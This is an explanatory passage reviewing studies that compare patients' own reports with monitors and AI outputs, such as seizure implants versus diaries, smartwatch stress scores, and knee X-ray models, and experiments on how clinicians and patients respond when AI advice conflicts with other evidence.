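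*Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes a hypothetical patient who comes to a psychiatric emergency department with distressing suicidal thoughts, low mood and anxiety. A model predicts that the patient is unlikely to need urgent care, largely because of an earlier diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and the department refers the patient elsewhere. The patient has first-person authority over the thoughts and the distress, but not over what they will do tonight, which both the patient and the model can only predict. The suicidal thoughts are still important evidence for that prediction, and the model gave too little weight to what had changed since the earlier diagnosis. A clinician should have examined the patient before anyone acted on the model's prediction. An examination would also have been needed if the patient had denied having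 suicidal thoughts and the model had predicted danger, since people sometimes hide such thoughts.

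## Studies that compare monitors with patients' own reports

How much weight a patient's account deserves relative to a monitor's output depends partly on how often the two match, which researchers can measure by collecting both from the same people for months. Epilepsy is a useful place to start because instruments can record seizures in the brain, and many seizures impair the patient's awareness or memory. Doctors still rely mostly on diaries in which patients note their seizures, and trials of new epilepsy drugs usually use diary counts as their main measure of success.

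### How an implant records seizures

During a seizure, large groups of brain cells fire together in an abnormal rhythm. An electroencephalogram (EEG) uses electrodes to detect the resulting changes in voltage. Electrodes on the scalp can be used for a few weeks at most, because they can injure the skin and the signal gets worse. Electrodes inside the skull last longer but can cause severe complications. A newer type sits under the scalp but outside the skull.

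In *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography*, Viana, Duun‐Henriksen and colleagues (2025) tested such an implant for up to 15 months in ten adults in London whose seizures had continued despite medication. Surgeons made a 25-millimetre cut behind the ear and placed a thin lead under the scalp, pointing towards the area where earlier tests had found the strongest seizure activity. The lead recorded two channels of EEG on one side of the head, and a unit worn outside the body powered it and stored the data. Participants recorded for a median of 18.8 hours a day, and nearly 72,000 hours in total.

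The recordings were far too long for anyone to read closely, so software first flagged stretches that looked like seizures. It made a median of 3.4 false detections a day. An EEG specialist and an experienced technologist then examined each flagged stretch, using the patient's earlier seizures as a guide. They also checked the two hours before and after every diary entry and a random tenth of the recording. If the software had caught fewer than 80% of a patient's seizures, they reviewed that patient's entire recording.

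The final count therefore came from an expert's reading of the recording. The software alone would have done worse, with a median sensitivity of 70.5% and results that ranged from excellent to poor across participants. The technologist and one author worked for UNEEG Medical, which makes the implant.

### Seizures missing from the diaries

The experts identified 754 seizures. While the implant was recording, participants made 506 entries in a diary app. Viana and colleagues matched an entry to a recorded seizure if the two were no more than two hours apart.

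| | Seizure on the recording | No identifiable seizure on the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Diary entry | 366 | 140 |
| No diary entry | 388 | – |

The diaries omitted 52% of the recorded seizures, including three of the ten convulsive seizures, which are the most dangerous type. About 27% of the diary entries had no identifiable seizure on the recording.

Viana and colleagues summarised agreement with the F1 score, which is twice the number of matches divided by the sum of recorded seizures and diary entries. A score of 1 means that every recorded seizure has a matching diary entry and vice versa. The overall score was 0.58 (732 ÷ 1,260), but individual participants' scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.97, so a physician who knows only that patients miss half of their seizures on average knows very little about how accurate a particular patient's diary is.

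Some patients probably omit seizures because they don't notice them, forget them afterwards or are too confused to write them down. Those who have a great many may lose interest in recording them. The omissions can also mislead a doctor about when seizures happen. One participant's diary suggested a strong daily cycle, but the recording showed no significant cycle. The participant had not reported many of the seizures that happened at night.

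The figures depend on how strictly researchers match the two records. An earlier paper from the same trial, *230 days of ultra long‐term subcutaneous EEG* (Viana, Duun‐Henriksen and colleagues, 2020), describes one woman who reported 22 seizures while the implant recorded 32. The days with diary entries agreed well with the days with recorded seizures, but when the researchers required a match within one hour, only nine of the 32 recorded seizures had an entry. Looser matching counts more coincidences as matches. If someone has an average of one seizure a day at random times, an entry made at an arbitrary moment has about a 15% chance of falling within two hours of a seizure.

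### Seizure counts after a change of medication

A diary that always contained half of a patient's seizures would still be useful for judging a drug, because a real fall of 40% would appear as a fall of 40%. The diary becomes misleading if the share that the patient reports also changes. For example, a patient might have 20 seizures a month and report half of them. A new drug then cuts the number to 12.5 but also makes the patient more alert, so they report 80%. The diary shows ten seizures a month both before and after the change, so the drug appears to have had no effect.

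Viana, McWilliam and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Antiseizure Medication Change Using Ultra Long‐Term Electroencephalogram*, looked for such effects in 65 adults at nine European centres. The implants recorded 9,190 seizures, about twice the 4,850 that patients or their carers reported. Some of the data came from earlier studies, probably including the London one, so the two results are not fully independent. Each patient's weekly or monthly diary counts followed the recorded counts only loosely, so the share of seizures that patients reported evidently varied over time.

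The researchers then examined 160 changes of medication. For each one, they compared whether the diary and the implant showed an increase, a decrease or no change in seizure frequency. The two sources differed in 36% to 50% of cases, depending on the direction of the medication change and the length of the comparison. In 11% to 21% of cases, one source showed an improvement and the other a deterioration.

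Some of this disagreement must be due to chance. Most of the dose changes were small, and a difference of one seizure counted as a change, although allowing a margin of up to five seizures gave broadly similar results. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between diary and implant in the size of the change in seizure counts.

The clearest difference appeared after dose reductions. The researchers counted the seizures in the two weeks before a reduction and measured how long it took to reach the same number afterwards, which should be about 14 days if nothing had changed. The median was 10 days according to the implants and 17 according to the diaries. The recordings therefore suggested that seizures became more frequent after the reduction, while the diaries suggested they became slightly less frequent. A doctor tapering a drug with only the diary might well have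 continued. Viana and colleagues nevertheless describe the implant as a complement to the diary, and say that researchers still need to work out how much weight to give each.

### A patient who changed her mind about surgery

Unreported seizures can also affect much larger decisions. *Value of ultralong‐term subcutaneous EEG monitoring for treatment decisions* (Hirsch, Novitskaya and Schulze‐Bonhage, 2023) describes a 52-year-old nurse who had had seizures since she was 32 and often remembered nothing about them. In 2015, a week of video and EEG monitoring in hospital captured eight seizures, but she never pressed the alarm button she was meant to use when she noticed one. She later lost her driving licence after an accident apparently caused by a seizure. When she returned to the clinic hoping to drive again, she reported that she was free of seizures, but two days of monitoring captured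 two more.

Surgery was an option because most of her seizures began in the right temporal lobe, the part of the brain behind the temple. But three of the 25 seizures recorded in hospital had begun on the left, which reduced the chance that an operation on the right would stop them all. She declined surgery and reported no seizures for the next 11 months. She then broke her tailbone in an unexplained fall down the stairs, and her doctors offered her an implant over the right temporal lobe.

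In 11 months the implant recorded 66 seizures and the patient reported four, only two of which coincided with a recorded seizure. Of the 52 seizures recorded in the first seven months, 63% happened at night. Adding another drug reduced the number of seizures for a while, but it rose again and she had another fall. After seeing the recordings, she chose to have the front two-thirds of her right temporal lobe removed.

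Her doctors had suspected for years that she was underreporting, but telling her so, even many times, might not have changed her mind. The recording gave her information she could not have obtained from memory, and the decision remained hers. The monitor changed her choice, but Hirsch and colleagues do not report how the operation turned out, so the case does not show that the new choice was better.

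The recording established that she had far more seizures than she knew. Hirsch and colleagues think it also supported the view that most of them came from the right side, but the evidence for this is weaker because an implant on the right is a poor way to count seizures on the left. If the proportion seen in hospital had continued, she would have had about nine left-sided seizures as well as the 66, and the implant might have missed them.

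### Diary entries without a recorded seizure

The same limitation affects the 140 diary entries in the London study that matched no recorded seizure. Some may describe real seizures that the device missed, because two channels on one side of the head cover only part of the brain. A seizure that stays on the other side, or deep inside the brain, may never reach the electrode. Chewing, walking and other movements also create electrical noise that can hide a seizure.

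The types of seizure that participants reported support this explanation. In 95 of the 140 unmatched entries, the participant described a seizure during which they remained aware. Of the entries describing such seizures, 40% had no match, compared with 15% of those describing impaired awareness. Even a full set of scalp electrodes often fails to detect seizures with preserved awareness. The implant is least reliable at detecting the seizures that patients are best able to notice and remember.

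Some of the entries were probably still mistaken. People with epilepsy can also have panic attacks or faints, which can feel like seizures. The woman in the 2020 report had seizures on both sides of the brain but an implant only on the left, which could have missed seizures on the right. Those seizures may not explain her unmatched entries, because in hospital the seizures that stayed on the right had caused no symptoms, and all those with symptoms had reached the left. This evidence is not conclusive, since her medication had been lower in hospital, which may have helped seizures to spread.

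A patient can say with authority that they felt strange at four o'clock, but "I had a seizure at four o'clock" is a conclusion about the brain. To check it, a physician needs electrodes over both sides of the head and preferably a video. Viana and colleagues did not do this check in the London study because their hospital's monitoring unit was in heavy demand, and some participants had seizures so rarely that doctors would probably have had to reduce their medication to capture one in time.

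### Stress scores and how people feel

A watch's data are much weaker grounds for correcting its wearer about stress. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, gave students in the Netherlands a Garmin watch for 85 days. Four times a day, a phone app prompted them to rate the statements "I feel stressed right now" and "I feel tired right now" from 1 to 7. Each morning they also rated how well they had slept.

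The researchers compared these ratings with the watch's stress score, its "body battery" (an estimate of the wearer's energy reserves) and its record of hours slept. They excluded people with too little data, which left 781 students in the comparison for tiredness, 730 for stress and 709 for sleep.

| Students' rating | Watch measurement | Change in the watch measurement per extra point in the rating | Standardised association |
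|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Stress score, 0 to 100 | 0.49 points higher | 0.026 |
| Tiredness | Body battery, 0 to 100 | 1.55 points lower | −0.082 |
| Sleep quality | Time asleep | About 20 minutes longer | 0.26 |

The standardised association puts the three results on a common scale, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. For stress it was almost zero. If a student's rating rose from the lowest possible value to the highest, their stress score would rise by only about three points on average. The score was about 23 points higher at the evening survey than at the morning one, regardless of the student's rating. The relationship also varied so much between students that, under the model's assumptions, higher ratings went with lower stress scores for roughly one in three.

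The watch data agreed slightly better with people's reports of tiredness than with their reports of stress. Agreement was strongest for sleep, although the study compared how well people said they slept with how long they slept, and people can sleep for a long time but still sleep badly. Siepe and colleagues repeated the stress and tiredness analyses with watch data from periods of 15 minutes to four hours, taken before, around or after each survey. Agreement for stress remained weak every time.

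The main reason is probably what the watch measures. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*, a study using the same model of watch, explains that software calculates a stress score every three minutes from heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats. One branch of the nervous system prepares the body for action, and another slows it down for rest. When the first dominates, the heart beats faster and more evenly. The software uses this pattern to estimate the balance between the two branches.

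Fear before an exam and excitement at a party can both shift the balance towards action. If distress and excitement produce a high score equally often, the score has a likelihood ratio of 1 for telling them apart, and better analysis of the same heartbeats can help only if the two states affect the heartbeats differently. The software stops estimating stress during physical activity, which removes most of the effect of exercise but not the effect of a thrilling film. Eiko Fried, a psychologist and co-author of the study, points out in Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* that a racing heart could equally mean that someone is afraid, excited or sexually aroused.

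*Are you stressed or just excited?*, another Dutch study, found this pattern in daily life. It followed 95 students for 28 days and asked about their emotions five times a day. High Garmin scores were associated with positive emotions of moderate or high intensity, but not with negative ones. Scores were lower when students felt calm or relaxed. The watch could apparently detect whether students were relaxed, but not whether they were in the unpleasant state that most people mean by stress.

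TechRadar's *I'm a smartwatch expert* defends the watches against headlines that called them useless, arguing that they were never meant to measure feelings. It explains that their stress scores reflect strain on the body from any source, including a hard workout or a cold. Siepe and colleagues cite a study that lends this some support. Garmin stress scores rose after vaccination even in people who reported no side effects, so the watch may have detected a real reaction that its wearers did not feel. On this view, the score and the wearer's report are both accurate, and they seem to conflict only because the score is called "stress".

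But calling the reading "stress" can affect the people who see it. Researcher Van der Mee told VU Amsterdam that many people believe a stress reading on their watch, and that this can make them worry or add to stress they already have. She gave the example of her husband, whose heart rate rises when he plays a video game he enjoys.

The students' ratings were imperfect too, since one question cannot cover everything people mean by stress. The average rating was only 2.4 out of 7, perhaps partly because the study excluded people with moderate or severe depression. With so little high stress in the data, any relationship would be harder to find. Oddly, about 57% of the watch's scores fell in the range that Garmin labels as rest, with a cluster at exactly 25, the top of that range. Siepe and colleagues suspect that Garmin adjusts the scores to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed.

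### X-rays and knee pain

No instrument measures pain directly, but a model can learn from patients' reports of it. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses a 2021 study in which Emma Pierson and colleagues examined X-rays of people with knee osteoarthritis (a breakdown of the joint) or a high risk of it. An X-ray is a single picture rather than continuous monitoring, but the study shows how much a model's results depend on whose judgement it learns from.

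Radiologists usually grade these X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grading may miss something inside it.

Pierson's team trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays, each paired with the patient's own pain score for that knee, and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of non-Black patients. Adjusting for the radiologists' standard grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's estimate instead reduced it to 6.1. The radiologists' grade thus accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's estimate for 43%.

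The images therefore contained signs related to pain that the standard grading missed, and a doctor who attributed the unexplained pain to stress would sometimes have been wrong. A network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the standard grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse groups.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents the study as a new use of such algorithms, because the researchers built theirs to remedy a disparity. A later article, *Machine learning for healthcare that matters*, overstates the result in saying that the model eliminated racial disparities in the assessment of X-rays, since more than half of the gap in pain remained unexplained. Pierson's team also could not identify which features of the knee the network was using. The network's estimates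 explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. Estimates with this accuracy can reveal a difference between groups, but they are far too imprecise to judge whether one person is exaggerating.

### How training labels decide whose reading a model reproduces

Pierson's network and a conventional one could look at identical X-rays and disagree, because they learned from different labels. A label is the answer that developers attach to each training example. Training adjusts the model until its outputs are as close as possible to the labels. If the developers measure closeness by the squared error, as they often do for numerical scores, the ideal output is an average:

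Ideal output = average label among all cases with the same input

Suppose three patients have X-rays that look the same to the model, and they rate their pain at 20, 50 and 80 out of 100. The model's best prediction is 50 for all three. This is only the average of what similar patients reported, including the third patient, but a doctor who sees the prediction may think that the third patient is overstating their pain by 30 points.

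A model trained on radiologists' grades predicts the grade a radiologist would give. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* warns that this approach treats clinicians' judgement as the truth and limits the model to their current performance. Pooling many radiologists' grades can raise that limit, but the model still learns the errors they share. If a patient's pain comes from something radiologists do not grade, both the radiologist and the model could therefore disagree with the patient's report.

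The choice of labels would matter just as much for seizures. If developers trained a detector on diary entries, its training data would label hundreds of night-time seizures as ordinary sleep, and it would learn to classify them that way. Labels from EEG experts avoid that problem, but they train the detector to match the experts' judgement of what a seizure looks like. In the London study, the reviewers discussed examples with a second specialist, but Viana and colleagues did not measure how often different experts would have marked the same seizures.

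Stress researchers often label their data by what volunteers were doing rather than by what a patient or physician reported. In laboratory studies, they commonly compare a stressful task, such as mental arithmetic or public speaking, with a period of rest. A model trained to separate the two learns to recognise the task, even in volunteers who don't find it stressful. Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, reviewed 134 studies of stress detection in students and found that half of them (67) used one dataset of 15 people, 12 of whom were men. Dozens of models may therefore agree with one another mainly because they learned from the same few volunteers.

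### Choosing the reference standard

The choice of reference standard can change whether the patient or the monitor appears less accurate. In the London study, 366 seizures matched between the diary and the implant, making up 72% of the diary entries and 49% of the implant's detections. With the diary as the standard, the implant detected 72% of seizures and 49% of its detections were correct, whereas with the implant as the standard, patients reported 49% of seizures and 72% of their entries were correct. These percentages cannot be used to determine which standard is right, because both interpretations rely on the same matches and totals.

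The instrument should be the standard for counting seizures that impair awareness, because it records the seizures themselves, while the impairment can keep patients from noticing them. Researchers have also checked it against a better method, hospital video and EEG. In a study cited in Viana and colleagues' 2026 paper, experts who read the implant's full recordings found every seizure that the hospital method had captured, but they found only 67% when they read just the stretches flagged by software. A recorded seizure is therefore strong evidence that one happened, but a recording without seizures is weaker evidence that none did, especially if nobody has read all of it.

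The patient should be the standard for how much something hurts or how stressed they feel, but a stress score can also be tested in other ways if the test fits the purpose. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues, 2025) tested Garmin's score in a laboratory against both a chest strap that records the heart's electrical activity and volunteers' own ratings. The score rose during stressful tasks and correlated with the strap's measurements, but it was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people felt. Heart rate alone was a better predictor. A score can therefore measure bodily arousal reasonably well but distress poorly, and a company that sells one should state which it has tested.

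In other disputes, neither the patient's report nor the monitor can serve as the standard. If a patient reports a seizure with preserved awareness and an implant on one side of the brain records nothing, the physician can't assume that either is right and needs a recording that covers more of the brain. An implant may also accurately record a seizure that causes no detectable symptoms, but whether such seizures need treatment is controversial. To settle that, researchers would have to find out whether treating them prevents injuries or memory problems, which neither a diary nor a seizure count can show.

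Knee pain raises the same difficulty. The patient knows how much the knee hurts but not whether the cause is in the joint, and radiologists and Pierson's network give different answers. Her team calculated that using the network's estimate in place of the standard grade could raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. They had no data on whether those operations would relieve pain. A trial could test this by offering surgery to some of the patients whom only the network rates as severe and asking them a year later how much their knees hurt.

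## Experiments on how clinicians and patients respond to disagreement

Once researchers have a reference standard, they can give participants AI advice known to be right or wrong and see how they react. Most of these experiments use scans, written cases or invented diseases instead of continuous monitoring, but they still recreate the position of a clinician or patient faced with a machine's output that conflicts with other evidence.

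### Trusting an AI system too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine, even against other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that this bias can lead to errors of commission or omission. A nurse who treats a patient for low oxygen, although the sensor has visibly slipped off the finger, makes an error of commission. A doctor who ignores chest pain because no alarm has sounded makes an error of omission. The patients who doubted Cohen's diagnosis of hypertension because their watch had not alerted them reasoned similarly.

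People can also reject good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) calls too much reliance "misuse" and too little "disuse", and attributes disuse to clinicians' attachment to their own judgement. Other researchers call reluctance to trust software "algorithm aversion".

Researchers need to measure separately how often clinicians accept correct recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones, because the overall acceptance rate combines the two. A clinician who accepts 80% of an AI system's recommendations might be accepting all the correct ones and none of the wrong ones, or 80% of each.

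### A classification that the evidence contradicted

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI system was wrong if they could see how their own patients fared. In the first experiment, 105 physicians imagined treating a fictitious disease with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

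The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both, the difference between the two recovery rates. In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

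| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 0.91 |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 0.70 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | 0.95 |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0.69 |

The effect size here is the average gap between the two groups of patients divided by how much that gap varied from physician to physician. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

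The labels probably misled physicians partly by changing which outcomes they saw. In the second experiment, physicians treated an average of about 23 patients labeled "highly sensitive", of whom about 16 recovered, and 11 patients with the other label, of whom about 8 recovered. Someone who remembers the number of recoveries instead of the rate will think the drug works twice as well in the first group. Physicians also left an average of only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little chance to notice that most of those patients recovered anyway. Physicians who gave more doses tended to rate the useless drug higher, but this correlation doesn't prove that the extra doses caused the higher ratings.

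Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate bias from reasonable deference. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI system had been validated. By Bayes' rule, how much the results should have changed their minds depends on the recovery rate they took the labels to imply. Suppose a physician in the first experiment was 90% sure that the labels were right, and took them to mean that only 40% of "low sensitivity" patients would recover on the drug. The average physician treated about 17 of these patients and saw about 12 recover. That result is about 26 times as likely if the true recovery rate is 70% as if it is 40%, so the physician's confidence in the labels should have fallen to about 26%. If the physician had instead expected 60% to recover, the same result should have lowered it only to about 86%.

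The ratings of the useless drug are harder to defend, because physicians could see that most untreated patients recovered. But the AI system may not have caused these ratings. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients would recover anyway, and neither experiment had a comparison group that saw no labels or one that saw labels from a human expert. An earlier version of the study by Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in internet volunteers without explicitly attributing the labels to AI. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI also did not predict how they treated patients. The experiments are therefore good evidence that physicians can trust a classification over the outcomes they see, but weak evidence that they do so because it came from AI.

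### Correct and incorrect advice

Other experiments give clinicians cases they are trained to judge. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

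| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists correctly assessed fewer than half of the wrongly rated mammograms. The practical effect depends on how often a real system is wrong. At the study's error rate of 30%, the inexperienced radiologists would be right about 62% of the time overall. If only 5% of the ratings were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, they would be right about 77% of the time.

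Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians received sound recommendations for all six cases, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three. About 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

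Physicians given sound advice by ChatGPT ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for physicians given some flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the physicians given flawed advice were right in about 62% of the cases with errors. The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice, and it doesn't show that physicians would have done better without ChatGPT. The trial used GPT-4o, which is now old, but this matters little because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

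Wrong advice can also seem more harmful than it is if it comes with harder cases. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* asked primary care physicians and medical students to diagnose ear infections from 21 images, first alone and then with an invented AI diagnosis that was wrong for three images. Participants did worse on those three images even before they saw the advice. The advice widened this gap but raised overall accuracy from 64% to 75%.

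*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports more favourable results for clinicians. Ear specialists and trainees made 1,300 assessments of eardrum images, then saw an AI recommendation and could change their diagnosis. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 cases. Their final diagnosis was correct in 379 of the 395 cases where they accepted its recommendation, but in only 33 of the 104 where they rejected it.

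These counts give bounds on how well the clinicians told good advice from bad. The AI was wrong in the 16 cases in which clinicians accepted its advice and ended up with a wrong diagnosis, and in the 33 cases in which they rejected its advice and were right. In another 71 cases they rejected the advice and were wrong, and the AI may have been right or wrong. Either way, the clinicians accepted at least 84% of the correct recommendations that contradicted them and at most 33% of the incorrect ones.

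The clinicians' final diagnosis was right in 412 of the 499 disagreements. Always accepting the AI's recommendation would have given between 379 and 450 correct diagnoses, depending on those 71 unclear cases, so the results don't show whether deferring every time would have been better. Overall, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the AI's output and replaced 46 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. Oddly, the AI had agreed with the original correct diagnosis in 33 of those 46 cases.

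The difference from Vinas and colleagues' results is probably due in part to what the participants knew. Ear specialists can look at the eardrum again, but participants judging a fictitious disease have no prior experience of it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies that analysed correct and incorrect advice separately. Incorrect advice often made performance worse, but in two of them participants agreed with it less often than with correct advice. Some evidence also suggested that experts were harder to mislead.

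### Unwarranted distrust

The same expertise can make clinicians too reluctant to follow good advice. In the eardrum study, professors accepted 66% of the recommendations that contradicted them, compared with 84% for senior trainees and 80% for junior ones. When professors rejected a recommendation, their final diagnosis was wrong in 15 of 26 cases. Junior trainees were wrong more often when they did so, in 40 of 48 cases.

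*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that in examinations for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Of the decisions they changed, 9% went from correct to incorrect even though the AI was right. Experienced examiners did this more often than others, and remained more confident whether or not the AI was correct.

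Some of this distrust may be caution. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* measured, in two experiments, how long people took to accept or reject the same kinds of advice from an AI system or a human. They took longer over AI advice in both, and in one they also agreed with it less often on difficult cases. A statistical model of their response times suggested that they wanted more evidence before accepting or rejecting AI advice. Extra scrutiny is useful if it helps people detect errors, but a physician who needs more evidence to accept a correct alarm may act too late.

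### Changing how clinicians receive advice

If clinicians can err both by following AI when it is wrong and by rejecting it when it is right, telling them to trust it less will replace some errors with others. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports this trade-off in three randomised experiments on AI-assisted decisions. People who always saw a second opinion alongside the AI recommendation relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but also failed more often to follow it when it was right. Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement requires a second physician only when the first one and the AI conflict, so this side effect could occur only in those cases.

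Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. This supports Kempt and Nagel's suggestion that diagnostic software should respond only after the physician has committed to an answer.

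Another approach is to warn clinicians when a recommendation looks doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians, who diagnosed six written cases with help from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others, though this estimate is quite uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

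The traffic light averaged the ratings of three language models from different families. It could help physicians as long as those models did not share ChatGPT's mistake. If they did, the light would be green for a wrong diagnosis and might worsen automation bias.

### Patients and a disputed lung scan

Patients who learn that their physician and an AI system disagree about a scan usually cannot check it themselves. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having had a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. Each participant received one of four versions of the result.

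In the low-risk reading, the scan showed a 7-millimetre nodule with a 1–2% risk of cancer, and the radiologist advised repeating the scan in six months. In the medium-risk reading, the nodule measured 9 millimetres, the risk was 5–15%, and the radiologist advised an immediate PET-CT, a more detailed scan. Participants rated their agreement with the radiologist's advice from 1 to 6 and chose which scan to have next. The last column of the table is based on their choices.

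| Radiologist's advice | AI's advice | Agreement with radiologist | Followed radiologist | Chose PET-CT now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat in six months | No AI | 4.57 | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| Repeat in six months | Repeat in six months | 4.55 | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| PET-CT now | Repeat in six months | 4.63 | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Repeat in six months | PET-CT now | 4.01 | 47.9% | 52.1% |

Participants agreed significantly less with a radiologist who advised less testing than the AI did, and rated that radiologist lower as a provider (6.82 out of 10, compared with about 7.5 in the other versions). On average, they did not respond less favorably to a radiologist who advised more testing than the AI did, nor did they respond more favorably to one who agreed with the AI.

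In the study by Madanay and colleagues, participants took the AI's warning seriously but gave the radiologist's more weight. About 15 percentage points more people chose an immediate PET-CT when only the AI advised it than when neither did, and the increase was about 28 points when only the radiologist advised it. These choices support a more modest conclusion than their suggestion that patients may trust AI over a clinician when the AI finds something more serious.

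Wanting to be safe is enough to explain why only the radiologist who advised less testing lost support, so the asymmetry also doesn't require any special distrust of doctors. In both versions with a disagreement, the patient has one estimate of 1–2% and another of 5–15%, and averaging the midpoints gives a risk of nearly 6%. Someone who wants a PET-CT at any risk above 4% would therefore want one whichever party gave the higher figure, and would disagree with a radiologist who advised waiting but agree with one who advised the test.

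People's thresholds differ, however. Madanay and colleagues asked participants whether they generally preferred to take action or wait, and to do everything possible or only what was necessary. They classed 40% as maximisers, who favour more care, 19% as minimisers, who favour less, and the rest as neutral. When the radiologist advised more testing than the AI, maximisers' agreement was 0.82 points higher than neutral participants', and minimisers' was 0.43 points lower. These reactions largely cancelled out in the average, so a radiologist whose patients mostly prefer less care might well be penalised for advising more.

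When the radiologist advised less testing than the AI, maximisers' agreement was 0.47 points lower than neutral participants'. Minimisers' agreement was 0.14 points higher than neutral participants', but this difference was not statistically significant. Madanay and colleagues suggest that minimisers may not have welcomed the advice more because they considered the AI more accurate, or because the mention of cancer frightened them into wanting the test. The study may also have been too small to detect a difference, since it had only 302 minimisers across four versions and the margin of error allows for an increase of almost half a point.

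The penalty could still influence physicians. Madanay and colleagues worry that radiologists will feel pressure to agree with an AI system or advise more tests than it does, which would lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies. A physician who dismisses a monitor's false alarm could face the same pressure.

### A second opinion during the consultation

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a conversation instead of a written result in *When AI Disagrees*. According to Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, 135 US adults had an online session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex concluded that cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on patterns of thought and behaviour, would suit the participant. It then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

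Disagreement made the medical advice seem more uncertain and reduced trust in the doctor. According to the journal paper's abstract, agreement made the recommendation more credible but also made the doctor seem lazier. Penn State's press release instead attributes the impression of laziness to disagreement. The journal abstract is the better authority, and it matches the abstract of a 2025 conference paper on the same experiment, *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients’ Trust*. A plausible explanation is that a doctor who consults an AI and then repeats its answer seems to have handed over part of the work.

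The results depended on how human-like participants found Dr. Alex, and 135 people is a small sample for testing such conditional effects. Participants may also judge laziness differently in a chatbot than in a doctor they meet in person. The effect of disagreement on uncertainty was especially strong among people who believed machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

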